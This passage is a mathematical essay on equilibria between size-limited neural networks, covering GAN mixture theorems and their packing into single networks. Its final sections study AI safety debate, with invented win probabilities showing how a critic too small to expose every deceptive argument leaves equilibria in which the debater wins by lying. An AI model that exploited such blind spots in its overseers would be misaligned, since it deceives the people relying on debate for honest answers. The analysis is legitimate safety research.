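Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the value of the game is *V*, and the maximiser has *N* pure strategies. The minimiser draws *k* pure strategies from its optimal mixture, allowing repeats, and from then on plays a random member of this list. Against any one opposing strategy, the list's payoff is the average of *k* independent numbers between 0 and 1, each with an expected value of at most *V*. Hoeffding's inequality, a Chernoff-type bound on how far such averages stray from their expected value, gives

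$$\Pr\big[\text{average} \ge V+\varepsilon\big] \;\le\; e^{-2k\varepsilon^2}.$$

The expected number of opposing strategies that reach *V* + ε is therefore at most *N* times this. It is below 1 when

$$k \;>\; \frac{\ln N}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

The number of such strategies is a whole number, so if its average over all possible lists is below 1, at least one list has none. Against that list, every opponent's payoff is below *V* + ε.

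For example, if *N* = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, 346 draws are enough. Each opposing strategy then has a probability of at most 0.00099 of reaching *V* + 0.1, so the expected number that do is at most 0.99. This is just below 1, which is enough to guarantee that a suitable list exists. With twice as many draws, the expected number falls below 0.001, so almost every list works.

The maximiser can shorten its own mixture in the same way. If both players do so, each list's worst-case payoff is within ε of the value, and neither player can gain more than 2ε by switching.

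The length of the list depends on how many strategies the opponent has, not on how many the player has, and it grows only with the logarithm of that number. Lipton and Young used this to study players of limited size. In one of their games, one player picks a circuit described by *s* bits, and the other picks an *n*-bit input on which the circuit has to answer a yes-or-no question. The number of such circuits is at most 2<sup>s</sup>, so its base-2 logarithm is at most *s*. They conclude that, for large *n*, if *s* is at most 1/(27*n*) of the size needed to be right on every input, there is a list of 9*s* inputs such that every circuit of size *s* gets at least a sixth of them wrong.

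### How many components this takes

The same formula gives a bound for any opponent whose strategies we can count. For ε = 0.1 and payoffs between 0 and 1:

| Opposing strategies | ln *N* | Components |
|---|---|---|
| The three moves of rock-paper-scissors | 1.1 | 55 |
| Every 500-token reply to one question, from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens | 5,756 | about 290,000 |
| Every network with a billion 16-bit parameters | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ | about 5.5 × 10¹¹ |

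Each bit in the opponent's weights adds about 35 components, and each token (a word or part of a word) in its reply adds about 576. Reducing ε to 0.01 multiplies every figure by 100.

These are worst-case upper bounds, and a particular game may need far fewer components. Rock-paper-scissors needs three, although the bound is 55. A game with a pure equilibrium needs one component per player, however many strategies there are. The count for networks also treats every pattern of bits as a different strategy, although many patterns compute the same function. Storing the weights in 32 bits instead of 16 would double the bound while hardly changing what the networks can do.

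The second bound is much smaller than the third because it counts the opponent's possible replies rather than the networks that could produce them. Adding more questions barely changes it. With a million possible questions, the list has to work for every pair of a question and a reply, but that takes only about 690 more components. The bound holds for opponents of any size, since every opponent chooses a reply to each question, perhaps at random. But it assumes that the opponent replies without seeing what the player has written. An opponent that reads the player's statement first can choose a different reply to each possible statement. This gives it vastly more strategies, so the third bound becomes the smaller one.

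Any bound that holds for all games must grow at least logarithmically with the number of pure strategies. *Small-Support Approximate Correlated Equilibria* (2013) describes a zero-sum game of Althöfer's with *m* strategies per player, in which every approximately optimal strategy for one of the players must mix at least a constant times log *m* pure strategies. *Empirical Distribution of Equilibrium Play and Its Testing Application* (2013) gives a similar example. *Settling the Support Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* (2026) proves a lower bound for random games as well. When the payoffs are random signs, the bound holds with high probability and grows with log² *N*. It applies to correlated equilibria, in which a shared signal may coordinate the players, and the logarithm is squared because the bound counts pairs of strategies. Payoffs between neural networks are much more regular than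 random signs, though, so we can't infer from these results how many components a GAN or a debate would need.

### The theorem for GANs

Arora and colleagues adapt the sampling argument to continuously varying weights by counting only discriminators that differ noticeably from one another.

The discriminator has *p* weights, which lie in a ball of radius 1, and its scores lie between 0 and 1. The measuring function *φ* is concave, takes values between −Δ and Δ, and has slope at most *L*<sub>φ</sub>. A change in a network's weights changes its output by at most *L* times as much, and a change in its input changes its output by at most *L*′ times as much. Two further assumptions are that the discriminator can output the constant 1/2 and that, for every point *x*, some setting of the generator's weights puts its samples as close to *x* as desired, on average.

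Theorem 4.2 then provides a list of

$$T \;=\; \frac{C\,\Delta^2\,p\,\log\!\big(L L' L_\varphi\, p/\varepsilon\big)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

generators, where *C* is a universal constant. Drawing one of them with equal probability, against the discriminator that always outputs 1/2, is an ε-equilibrium.

The proof begins by finding the value of the game, which is 2*φ*(1/2). The discriminator can guarantee this payoff by always answering 1/2. The generator can keep the payoff close to this value by drawing a real data point *x* and then using a network whose samples lie within a small distance *ζ* of *x*. The resulting mixture almost matches the data, and a discriminator's score cannot change much over a distance *ζ*, so its payoff is at most about *L*<sub>φ</sub>*L*′*ζ* higher than against a perfect copy of the data. Against a perfect copy, the discriminator gets the average of *φ*(*D*(*x*)) + *φ*(1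 − *D*(*x*)), which is at most 2*φ*(1/2) because *φ* is concave. Letting *ζ* shrink to zero therefore lowers the upper bound on the payoff to 2*φ*(1/2).

The next step is to draw a list of *T* generators from an optimal mixture. For any fixed discriminator, a Chernoff bound shows that the probability of its payoff against the list exceeding the game's value by more than ε/2 shrinks exponentially in *T*ε²/Δ².

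There are infinitely many discriminators, so we cannot add up these probabilities. Arora and colleagues therefore choose a net, a finite set of discriminators such that every permitted setting of the weights is close to that of some discriminator in the set. For example, rounding each weight to one of 200 values gives a net of 200<sup>p</sup> discriminators, and the logarithm of that number is about 5.3*p*. Larger networks need finer rounding because small errors in many weights add up, so the formula also has a *p* inside the logarithm. With *T* as large as the theorem requires, there is a list of generators against which no discriminator in the net has a payoff more than ε/2 above the value. Any other discriminator is close enough to one in the net that their payoffs differ by at most ε/2, so no discriminator has a payoff more than ε above the value.

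The generator has nothing to gain by switching, because a discriminator that always answers 1/2 yields the same payoff against every generator.

Halving ε slightly more than quadruples *T*, and doubling the discriminator's size slightly more than doubles it. The constants *L* and *L*′ can grow exponentially with the number of layers, but only their logarithms appear in the formula. The proof doesn't specify *C*, so the theorem gives the growth rate of *T* but not an actual number of networks. Arora and colleagues used at most five generators in their experiments.

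### What the assumptions do

The narrow generator in the first bell-curve game can approximate any point *x* by setting its scale to zero and its shift to *x*, which is why randomising over shifts could close the gap there. The generator in the reversed game cannot do this, so mixing does not help it and the discriminator keeps its advantage. If a generator cannot approximate single points, the value of the game may be above 2*φ*(1/2), and a discriminator that always answers 1/2 may no longer be optimal. As long as the weights are capped and the payoff is continuous, a mixed equilibrium still exists and sampling still approximates it, but the generator may not win and the discriminator may have to mix too.

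The other assumption, that some discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere, is easy to satisfy. A network with a sigmoid output does this if the weights and the constant in its final layer are all zero. Without such a network, the discriminator may have to mix to guarantee the value, as it does with three bumps in the circle game. Bounding the number of discriminators then takes a second sampling argument, with a net over the generator's weights. The value can also fall. Suppose the only available discriminators are the constants 0.9 and 0.1, and the payoff uses the logarithm. Both discriminators, and any mixture of them, get log 0.9 + log 0.1, about −2.41, against every generator. The constant 1/2 would get about −1.39.

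Even when both assumptions hold, the equilibrium can be a poor model of the data. The first step of the proof uses a mixture in which each generator reproduces a single real data point, so sampling *T* generators from it amounts to memorising *T* images. Arora and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a separate corollary, which shows that a discriminator with *p* parameters cannot distinguish the full data distribution from a random sample of roughly *p* log *p*/ε² of its points. A generator can therefore win by reproducing only that sample, because the discriminator is too small to detect the missing data.

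The theorem also requires a zero-sum game, which a prover-verifier game need not be. Barnett points out that Glicksberg's theorem still guarantees a mixed equilibrium without this condition, but he left open whether an approximate one needs only a realistic number of networks. *Empirical Distribution of Equilibrium Play and Its Testing Application* partly answers this for finite games, which include games between networks with finite-precision weights. It shows that sampling from an equilibrium gives approximate equilibria in which the number of strategies mixed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number available, even if the game isn't zero-sum. But such a game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, some of them useless, and sampling from a useless one gives a smaller approximate equilibrium that is also useless.

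### Averaging models instead of drawing weights

Gidel and colleagues mix models instead of weights. They allow a discriminator to be any average of permitted functions, and a generator to be any mixture of permitted distributions. Write hull(𝓕) and hull(𝓖) for these enlarged sets. Their Proposition 1 assumes that the original sets of models are compact and that the payoff *F̃* is concave in the function and convex in the distribution. The game between the enlarged sets then has a value:

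$$\sup_{f\in \text{hull}(\mathcal F)}\;\inf_{q\in \text{hull}(\mathcal G)} \tilde F(f,q) \;=\; \inf_{q\in \text{hull}(\mathcal G)}\;\sup_{f\in \text{hull}(\mathcal F)} \tilde F(f,q).$$

The enlarged sets are convex by construction. Under mild conditions, adding their limit points makes them compact, so Sion's theorem applies. The game's value still depends on the architecture and may differ from the value without size limits, because the enlarged sets contain only what the permitted networks can produce together.

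For generators, the two kinds of mixing give the same payoff. The GAN payoff is computed from images scored one at a time, and drawing a generator and then an image from it yields an image from the mixture distribution. The procedures differ only when one play produces several images. With the cat and dog generators, a player who draws a generator before play and then produces ten images gets ten cats or ten dogs, while a player who samples each image from the mixture usually gets some of each.

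Averaging the scores of several discriminator networks is a different strategy from drawing one of the networks at random before play. If one network always outputs 0.9 and another always outputs 0.1, their average is always 1/2 and has a payoff of −1.39, whereas drawing one of the two at random has an expected payoff of −2.41. The value of the game therefore depends on which kind of mixing we allow. Averaging is never worse for the discriminator when the payoff is concave in the discriminator's function, and the two strategies are equivalent when the payoff is linear, as in the Wasserstein GAN.

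Theorem 2 bounds the number of models that a player has to combine. It requires *F̃* to be bilinear, the weights to have length at most *R*, and the payoff to change by at most *L* times the change in the weights. If the opponent has *n* parameters, the number of models needed to come within ε of the value is at most

$$K_\varepsilon \;\le\; \frac{4D^2 n}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{4LR\sqrt n}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

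where *D* is the largest change in payoff that the player can cause by changing its own weights against a fixed opponent. (This is the version that Gidel and colleagues derive in their appendix; the main text has a slightly different logarithm.) The proof combines Lipton and Young's sampling with a net over the opponent's weights. With *D* = 1, ε = 0.1, a billion parameters and *LR* = 1,000, the bound is about 8 × 10¹², some fifteen times the count for 16-bit networks. This is again a worst case, and Gidel and colleagues expect the number to be small in practice. A discriminator that can output the constant 1/2, for example, needs only one model.

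Besides GANs, Theorem 2 covers other games in which both players are networks that turn noise into moves. One example is Colonel Blotto, where two commanders divide their soldiers among battlefields and each tries to win as many battlefields as possible. The expected payoff is linear in each player's distribution over moves, though not in the networks' weights.

The theorem doesn't cover the original GAN because that GAN's payoff contains a logarithm. When the payoff is bilinear, some single network is always a best response to a mixture, so the net only has to cover single networks. With the logarithm, the discriminator's best response may be an average of several networks. Gidel and colleagues note that a net over all such averages would also work, but its size may be hard to bound.

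## Building the mixture into one larger network

A generator takes random noise as its input. It can use part of that noise to select which of several smaller generators to imitate, so one large network can replace a mixture of them. The large network's weights are fixed, which makes it a pure strategy. A pair of large networks can therefore play the mixed equilibrium of a game between small ones without drawing any weights at random. However, the proofs guarantee each large network's performance only against opponents far smaller than itself.

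### Choosing a generator with random noise

In the circle game, the one-parameter generator always produces the same point, but the equilibrium requires each of the three real points to appear with probability 1/3. Suppose a larger generator receives a random number *h*₀ from N(0, 1). This number is below −0.43, between −0.43 and 0.43, or above 0.43 with probability 1/3 each, so the generator can output 0°, 120° or 240°, respectively.

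A ReLU network has to replace each jump between angles with a steep ramp. If each ramp is 0.01 wide, *h*₀ lands on one of the two ramps about 0.7 per cent of the time, and the generator then produces a point between two real ones. These points raise a one-bump discriminator's payoff from 0 to at most 0.007.

Theorem 4.3 of Arora and colleagues extends the idea to *T* generators with *p* parameters each. The large network receives the usual noise *h* as well as *h*₀, and passes *h* through all *T* generators side by side. Ramps turn *h*₀ into *T* switches *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>T</sub>. One switch is 1 and the rest are 0, unless *h*₀ falls on a ramp. If *a*<sub>i</sub>(*h*) is the output of generator *i* just before its final ReLU, the large network computes

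$$G(h_0,h) \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{T} \max\big(a_i(h) - M\,(1-x_i(h_0)),\; 0\big),$$

where *M* is larger than any output a generator can produce. When a switch is 1, its generator's output passes through unchanged. When a switch is 0, subtracting *M* makes the number negative and the ReLU turns it into 0. The sum is therefore the output of the selected generator alone.

If *h*₀ falls on a ramp with probability *δ*, the payoff changes by at most 2Δ*δ*, where Δ is the bound on the measuring function. Arora and colleagues start from a mixture that is within ε/2 of equilibrium and make *δ* at most ε/(4Δ), so the ramps change the payoff by at most another ε/2. The discriminator still outputs 1/2 on every input. This gives a pure ε-equilibrium with the same value, 2*φ*(1/2).

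The large generator has one more layer than its components and about *T* times as many parameters. Since *T* is itself roughly proportional to *p*, the total is of order

$$\frac{\Delta^2\,p^2\,\log(L L' L_\varphi\, p/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Doubling the size of the discriminator and of the component generators slightly more than quadruples the size of the larger network. Arora and colleagues point out that practical GANs use highly structured networks, such as convolutional ones, and that the selector adds parts without that structure. They leave open whether the original architectures have pure equilibria.

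A GAN generator can avoid the quadratic growth by storing images directly. The paper's corollary on memorisation implies that a random sample of about *T* real images is enough to fool a discriminator with *p* parameters. A network can store such a sample with one switch per image and one output weight per pixel value. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so if *p* is a million, storing an image takes about 1/325 as many parameters as a component generator. The total number of parameters then grows only slightly faster than *p*.

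But a discriminator of similar size can store the same images. It can give them a low score and everything else a high one, and if the real data are far more varied than the stored sample, it will almost always be right. The theorem is worded to include discriminators as large as the new generator, but its proof covers only those with the original *p* parameters. The stored-image example suggests that this restriction matters, because the generator that beats every small discriminator can lose badly to one of its own size. Some other pair of large networks might still be an equilibrium, but the theorem doesn't provide one.

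### Splitting a single random number

Gidel and colleagues aim for a similar result with ordinary fully connected networks and a wider range of games. They need one construction for averages of functions and another for mixtures of distributions.

By their Proposition 3, which deals with functions, the average of *K* networks with *p* parameters each is itself a network with *Kp* parameters, whatever the activation function. Placing the networks side by side and dividing their output weights by *K* gives the average exactly, without randomness.

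Proposition 2 deals with distributions, and each generator is a ReLU network whose only input is a random number *z*, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose there are ten generators, numbered 0 to 9, and *z* = 0.374. The large network can use the first decimal digit, 3, to select a generator and pass it the number formed by the remaining digits, 0.74, as its noise. This number is also spread evenly between 0 and 1 and does not depend on the first digit, so the output has exactly the distribution of the mixture.

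To build this, Gidel and colleagues squeeze each generator into its own tenth of the interval by multiplying its first-layer weights by ten. Each generator must output 0 outside its tenth. They assume that each generator is constant when its input is below 0 or above 1, so subtracting suitable ramps cancels its output there. The ramps add six parameters per generator. In general, *K* generators with *p* parameters each and weights of at most *R* become one network with *K*(*p* + 6) parameters and weights of at most *KR*. Its distribution is within 1/*R* of the mixture in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event.

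The restriction to one random number is severe, because a ReLU network with a single input can only produce images along one continuous path of straight segments. Gidel and colleagues regard the ReLU requirement as an artefact of their proof, but expect an extension to several random inputs to be very challenging. Arora and colleagues' selector seems to provide such an extension, at least for generators that end in a ReLU, because it uses a separate random number to make the choice and leaves the other noise unchanged. It requires an additional layer.

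Building a mixture into one network can also require larger weights. In the bell-curve game, the narrow generator restored the equilibrium by drawing its shift from N(0, 3). A single linear generator could do the same with a second noise input *z*′, by producing *z* + √3·*z*′, which follows N(0, 4). But its weights, 1 and √3, form a vector of length 2, and the game limits the length to 1. Adding more inputs gives the generator more parameters, but it can't make the samples any wider unless that limit is raised.

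### How small the opponents have to be

Theorem 1 of Gidel and colleagues combines the two propositions with their bound on the number of components. It requires a payoff that is linear in each player's model, as in the Wasserstein GAN or Colonel Blotto. Let *V* be the value of the game between mixtures of small networks with *p*<sub>ε</sub> parameters. When both players choose functions, there are two large networks with *p* parameters, *w*\* for the maximiser and *θ*\* for the minimiser, such that

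$$F(w^*,\theta) \;\ge\; V-\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad F(w,\theta^*) \;\le\; V+\varepsilon \quad\text{for all } w, \theta \text{ with } p_\varepsilon \text{ parameters}.$$

(The published theorem puts the two guarantees within ε of each other, but its proof gives 2ε.) The appendix gives the size of the small networks as

$$p_\varepsilon \;=\; \frac{\varepsilon}{2D}\sqrt{\frac{p}{\ln\!\big(4LR\sqrt p/\varepsilon\big)}},$$

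where *D* is the range of the payoff, *L* is how fast the payoff can change with the weights, and *R* is the largest permitted weight. With *D*, *L* and *R* all equal to 1, the theorem covers opponents of the following sizes:

| Parameters of the large network | Opponents covered, ε = 0.1 | Opponents covered, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 420 | 39 |
| 1 trillion | 12,000 | 1,100 |

The version in the paper's main text has an unspecified constant in place of 1/(2*D*). Setting it to 1 would give about 900 and 25,000 for ε = 0.1, roughly twice the correct figures.

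The square root arises because doubling the opponent's size doubles both the number of components and the size of each, which quadruples the total. Against opponents with 420 parameters, the sampling argument needs up to 1.1 million components of 420 parameters each, or about 470 million parameters in all, which fits into a billion. The formula rounds its logarithm up, so a direct calculation gives 600 instead of 420, but the growth is the same, and a network a thousand times larger covers opponents only about 28 times larger.

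The guarantee is even weaker for generators. Each packed generator adds an error of up to *L̃*/*R*, where *L̃* is the most that the payoff can change per unit of total variation distance. Suppose *L̃* = 1. If *R* is also 1, this error can be as large as the whole range of the payoff, so the bound is trivial. In a game between two generators, *R* must be at least 20 to bring the bound on the total added error down to 0.1.

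The theorem also limits the opponents' weights to *Rp*<sub>ε</sub>/*p*, because squeezing *K* generators into one interval multiplies their first-layer weights by *K*. For a billion parameters and *R* = 20, that limit is about 0.0000075, and a network with weights that small can hardly respond to its input. To cover opponents with weights up to 1, the large network would need weights up to about 3.5 million, and the opponents could then have about 290 parameters.

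Gidel and colleagues present their theorem as a principled explanation of why practitioners succeed with a single generator and a single discriminator, but its guarantee covers only smaller opponents, and the two networks of a real GAN are usually of comparable size. Their discussion of games such as StarCraft gives a better reason to study limited opponents. If the aim is to play well against people, it makes sense to train against opponents with human limitations, not ones that place units with inhuman precision to confuse the agent's vision system. A guarantee against smaller opponents may be enough for that purpose, but it is not enough for a debate between two copies of one model, which are the same size.

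Nobody appears to have tightened these bounds since. Zhao's monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), informally restates the GAN result that a mixture of polynomial size fools the discriminators and a "sufficiently large" generator can implement it. *DUEL* (2026) trains two neural networks, a Challenger and a Solver, against each other on questions about images. It uses Glicksberg's theorem, which requires bounded weights, to prove that their game has an equilibrium, but only in mixed strategies. The paper relies on weight decay and gradient clipping to bound the weights, although clipping limits the size of each training step, not of the weights. It remains open whether a single Challenger and a single Solver can be in equilibrium.

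### Sharing neurons between components

*Kp* undercounts the parameters in deep networks with ordinary dense layers. Placing *K* networks side by side makes each layer *K* times as wide, so the matrix between two layers has *K*² times as many entries. Most of these entries are zeros that keep the component networks separate, but a dense layer still includes them. If we count the zeros, a billion parameters are enough only for opponents with about six parameters at ε = 0.1, and a trillion are enough for opponents with about 57.

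Components that share neurons can recover most of this loss. *Circuits in Superposition 2*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes how to embed many small networks of width *d* in one network of width *D*. Each small neuron is copied onto several large ones, in such a way that two small networks never have more than one large neuron in common for any pair of their neurons. If at most *z* of the small networks are active at once, the number that fit is roughly

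$$\frac{D^2}{z^2 d^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. With *D* = 10,000 and *d* = 100, only 100 small networks fit side by side. If one is active at a time, sharing raises the limit to the order of 10,000.

A mixture of generators suits this method well, because each play uses only one component. The selector would have to act at the input to keep the other generators inactive. Arora and colleagues instead run all the generators and discard the unwanted outputs. The method doesn't help when averaging discriminators, because they all have to run at once. It is also only approximate, and it assumes that the small networks' weights are uncorrelated and that inactive networks tolerate a little noise. Its authors warn that practical details may require changes.

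Sharing neurons does not remove the quadratic growth. The large network must still have more parameters than the small networks combined, so *K* unrelated components of size *p* need at least about *Kp* parameters. Components could need fewer only if they resemble one another, as the stored images do.

Some evidence suggests that trained networks can share parameters in this way. Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019), in *Superposition of many models into one*, stored many models in a single set of parameters and could still retrieve each one, or train it for thousands of steps without much interference with the others. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports on a network with one hidden layer that had to compute more ReLU functions than it had hidden units. In earlier work, training such a network on squared error had not led it to compute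 with shared neurons. Training on the fourth power of the error apparently did, and each function received its own sparse code over the neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, treats it as an open question which training objectives lead to such circuits. These experiments also used small systems and did not involve an opponent.

### Equilibria between networks of equal size

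An equilibrium between players with the same size limit requires a large network that no opponent of its own size can beat. The same sampling and packing methods give a condition under which this happens. The bound that follows combines them in a new way and does not appear in the papers.

Write *v*(*a*, *b*) for the value of the game when the minimiser mixes networks of size *a* and the maximiser mixes networks of size *b*. A larger minimiser can only lower this value, and a larger maximiser can only raise it. Suppose that both players have networks of size *n*, and that two things hold:

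- A mixture of *k* networks of size *n*/*k* comes within ε of the best that such networks can guarantee against opponents of size *n*.
- One network of size *n* can implement that mixture.

Start with the minimiser. Its mixture of *k* small networks holds every maximiser of size *n* to at most *v*(*n*/*k*, *n*) + ε. A single network of size *n* can do the same, so

$$\min_\theta \max_w F(w,\theta) \;\le\; v(n/k,\,n)+\varepsilon.$$

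By the same reasoning, a single maximiser of size *n* can guarantee at least *v*(*n*, *n*/*k*) − ε. Subtracting the two gives a bound on the minimax gap between single networks of equal size:

$$\text{gap}(n) \;\le\; v(n/k,\,n) \;-\; v(n,\,n/k) \;+\; 2\varepsilon.$$

Any error from packing the mixture into one network adds to the right-hand side. If each player uses the network that is best when it has to commit first, neither player can gain more than the gap by switching networks. A small gap therefore guarantees a good approximate equilibrium in pure strategies.

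The difference *v*(*n*/*k*, *n*) − *v*(*n*, *n*/*k*) measures how much a *k*-fold advantage in size matters. If it is close to 0, two single networks of equal size have an approximate equilibrium. In the circle game, let size be the number of angles a player can set, so that a generator of size 3 produces three points with equal probability and a discriminator of size 3 averages three bumps. Mixtures of size-1 players already guarantee 0 against opponents of any size, so the value is 0 at all sizes and the difference is exactly 0. Three components are enough for these mixtures, and they fit exactly into one player of size 3. The bound therefore gives a gap of 0 between two players with three angles each, compared with a gap of 1 between players with one angle each.

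For debate, let the payoff be the probability that one debater wins. If the debaters have identical roles, *v*(*n*, *n*) is 1/2. Suppose that *k* = 10 and ε = 0.02, and that a debater ten times larger than its opponent wins 55 per cent of the time when both mix optimally. A single network of size *n* can then limit any opponent of its size to a winning probability of 0.55 + 0.02 = 0.57. When two copies of that network play each other, each wins half the time, so neither could gain more than 7 percentage points by changing its weights. These figures are invented. To get real ones, we would need to measure how much a larger debater gains from its size and how many distinct strategies a debater has to mix.

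Little is known about the second quantity, and the general bounds on it are too loose to help. For opponents with a billion parameters and ε = 0.1, with the other constants equal to 1, the bound of Gidel and colleagues on *k* is about 5,600 times *n*, which would leave each component about 1/5,600 of a parameter. Making the networks larger doesn't help, because *k* grows at least as fast as *n*. Accepting a larger error doesn't help either, because in any realistic case *k* falls below *n* only when ε exceeds the whole range of the payoff. Counting 16-bit networks instead still gives about 555 times *n*. With the worst-case *k*, the equal-size bound therefore gives no information for networks of any size.

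In the GANs of Arora and colleagues, under their assumptions, the value is 2*φ*(1/2) however large the two players are, so extra size doesn't help players who can mix freely. But a value that doesn't depend on size is not enough on its own. The discriminator needs only one component, while the generator needs more components as the discriminator grows, and a discriminator of equal size can store as many images as the generator can. If the data consist of a few distinct points, the generator can produce them all and the bound applies. If the data are more varied than any network of size *n* can reproduce, the bound gives no guarantee.

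The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The reversed bell-curve game has a pure equilibrium without any packing, because mixing doesn't help either player. A game between two large networks may have an equilibrium for the same reason, and a bound based on packing would not show this.

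## How size limits preserve, remove or create equilibria in a debate

A debate between two networks is useful only if its equilibria are honest, so it matters both whether a size limit leaves any equilibria and which ones it leaves. The limit removes strategies from the game, and its effect on the equilibria depends on which strategies it removes.

### What happens when strategies disappear

If (*w*\*, *θ*\*) is an equilibrium of a game without size limits, and both strategies fit into networks of the allowed size, then the pair is also an equilibrium of the limited game. Neither player could get a higher payoff by switching strategies alone in the original game, and the size limit only removes strategies they could switch to. The argument also holds for ε-equilibria and for games that are not zero-sum. The realisable GAN, in which a perfect generator and a constant discriminator are in equilibrium,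 is a special case.

If only *w*\* fits within the size limit, it still guarantees its player a payoff of at least *V* in a zero-sum game, because a guarantee that holds against every opponent also holds when some opponents are removed. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) relies on a guarantee of this kind, since its strategy for defending the correct answer runs within a fixed time limit. But another strategy may earn more than *V* against the weaker opponents that remain, in which case *w*\* is no longer a best response.

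A size limit can also create equilibria. If a pair of strategies is not an equilibrium, at least one player has a profitable deviation. If every profitable deviation requires a network larger than the limit allows, the pair becomes an equilibrium.

### A debate with two deceptive arguments

All of these effects appear in one small game. A debater answers a question, and a critic, the opposing debater, attacks the answer. The debater can argue honestly for the correct answer (H) or use one of two deceptive arguments for a wrong one (O1 and O2). Critic D1 can expose O1, critic D2 can expose O2, and critic D12 can expose both. The debater's probabilities of winning, which are invented, are:

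| Debater plays | against D1 | against D2 | against D12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| O1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| O2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the critic's network is large enough for D12, H against D12 is a pure equilibrium. Switching to either deception, O1 or O2, would lower the debater's payoff from 0.6 to 0.1, and every critic strategy does equally well against H. The debater is honest in every other equilibrium too, because a debater that sometimes plays O1 or O2 averages less than 0.6 against D12.

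If the critic's network has room for only one skill, it must be D1 or D2. The debater answers D1 with O2, the critic answers O2 with D2, the debater answers D2 with O1, and the critic returns to D1, so no pure equilibrium exists. The debater can guarantee 0.6 if it commits first but wins 0.9 if the critic commits first, so the minimax gap is 0.3. The closest the players can get to a pure equilibrium is a 0.3-equilibrium, H against either D1 or D2, in which the critic can't improve but the debater would gain 0.3 by lying.

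An even mixture of D1 and D2 makes honesty the debater's best strategy again. Each deception then wins half the time, (0.1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.5, while H still wins 0.6. Any probability of D1 between 37.5 and 62.5 per cent makes H at least as good as lying. The debater plays H in every mixed equilibrium of this game. A theorem that all pure equilibria are honest would be trivially true here, but a trainer who produced a single critic would face a debater that wins 90 per cent of the time by lying.

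If the critic can only play D1, perhaps because exposing O2 takes a larger network, then O2 against D1 is a pure equilibrium in which the debater lies and wins 0.9. Honesty still guarantees the debater 0.6, but lying now wins more. Mixing doesn't help because the critic has only one strategy. A trainer who checked only whether either player could improve would miss the dishonesty.

Mixing can also fail when the critic has plenty of strategies. Suppose there are *n* deceptive arguments and a critic can learn to expose any *k* of them. A critic that chooses its *k* skills at random exposes each argument with probability *k*/*n*, so a deception wins with probability

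$$0.9 - 0.8\,\frac{k}{n}.$$

A deceptive debater's probability of winning is at most 0.6 when *k*/*n* is at least 3/8. One skill out of two is therefore enough for an honest equilibrium, but one out of three is not. With one out of three, a debater who picks one of the three deceptions at random wins with probability 0.63 against every critic, which is better than honesty, so the mixed equilibrium is dishonest. Von Neumann's theorem guarantees that a mixed equilibrium exists, but not that it is honest.

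A limit on the debater can have the opposite effect. If the debater's network is too small for O2, H against D1 is a pure honest equilibrium, even though D1 could not expose O2. The honest equilibrium therefore depends on the critic's capacity relative to the deceptions that the debater can produce. If the debater's network is too small for H, every equilibrium is dishonest, although the debater usually loses against D12.

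In training, the cycle from D1 to O2, D2 and O1 would look like a critic that repeatedly loses an old skill as it learns a new one. Oliehoek and colleagues describe this behaviour in GANs, where a discriminator can learn to recognise certain fakes and then forget how once the generator stops producing them. Forgetting does not prove that the network is too small, because training may overwrite the old skill even in a network with room for both if it no longer sees examples that need the old one.

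### Why taking turns does not remove the problem

In a real debate, the critic reads the debater's argument before replying. If the players have no size limits, the critic can therefore wait to see whether it needs to expose O1 or O2, as backward induction shows.

A debate has an equilibrium in pure strategies if it has finitely many possible statements, a fixed length and a judge whose probability of siding with each player depends only on the transcript. The equilibrium can be found by working backwards. When only one statement remains, the last speaker can compare the possible endings and choose the best one. The previous speaker can predict that choice and pick the best statement in light of it, and so on back to the opening. This gives each player a best statement in every position, and these choices make up the two equilibrium strategies. Analyses of the debate game often assume very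 capable players. For example, *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) notes that Irving and colleagues did not formally analyse the game, and provides a formal analysis for superintelligent debaters.

In the small game above, the critic's strategy under backward induction is D12, which exposes whichever of O1 or O2 the critic hears. A critic with room for only one skill can recognize that the debater has used O2, but its weights may not allow it to produce the right reply. Training fixes those weights before the debate begins, and the critic must use the same weights in every position. The players take turns making statements, but neither chooses its weights in response to the opponent's statements.

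A classic limitation of small networks makes this concrete. Suppose there are four deceptive arguments, described by two yes-or-no features, and the critic has two possible replies. Reply A exposes the arguments with exactly one of the features, and reply B exposes the other two. An exposed argument wins with probability 0.1 and an unexposed one with probability 0.9. The critic is a single threshold unit, which adds up its weighted inputs and gives reply A if the total exceeds some threshold. Such a unit can choose the right reply for any three of the arguments but never for all four (the "XOR problem"). The outcome depends on the critic's size and on whether it can mix:

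- A single unit always leaves one argument unexposed. A debater that knows the weights can use that argument and win 90 per cent of the time.
- If the critic draws one of four units at random, each with a different blind spot, every deception escapes a quarter of the time and wins with probability 0.3. Honesty, at 0.6, is then the debater's best choice.
- A network with two hidden units gives the right reply to all four arguments, so the game has a pure honest equilibrium.

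The critic sees the debater's argument in full in every case.

A network of realistic size cannot store a separate reply for each position. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible openings of 500 tokens, while a billion 16-bit parameters hold only 1.6 × 10¹⁰ bits. The network must therefore use rules that each cover a huge number of positions. Good rules may well exist, and a network large enough to represent them all would have a pure equilibrium strategy. Backward induction doesn't establish that such rules exist or how large a network they would require.

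### Limits on computing time

Economists and computer scientists have studied similar effects in players with limited computing time. *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players* (Halpern, Pass and Reichman, 2015) uses games built from one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

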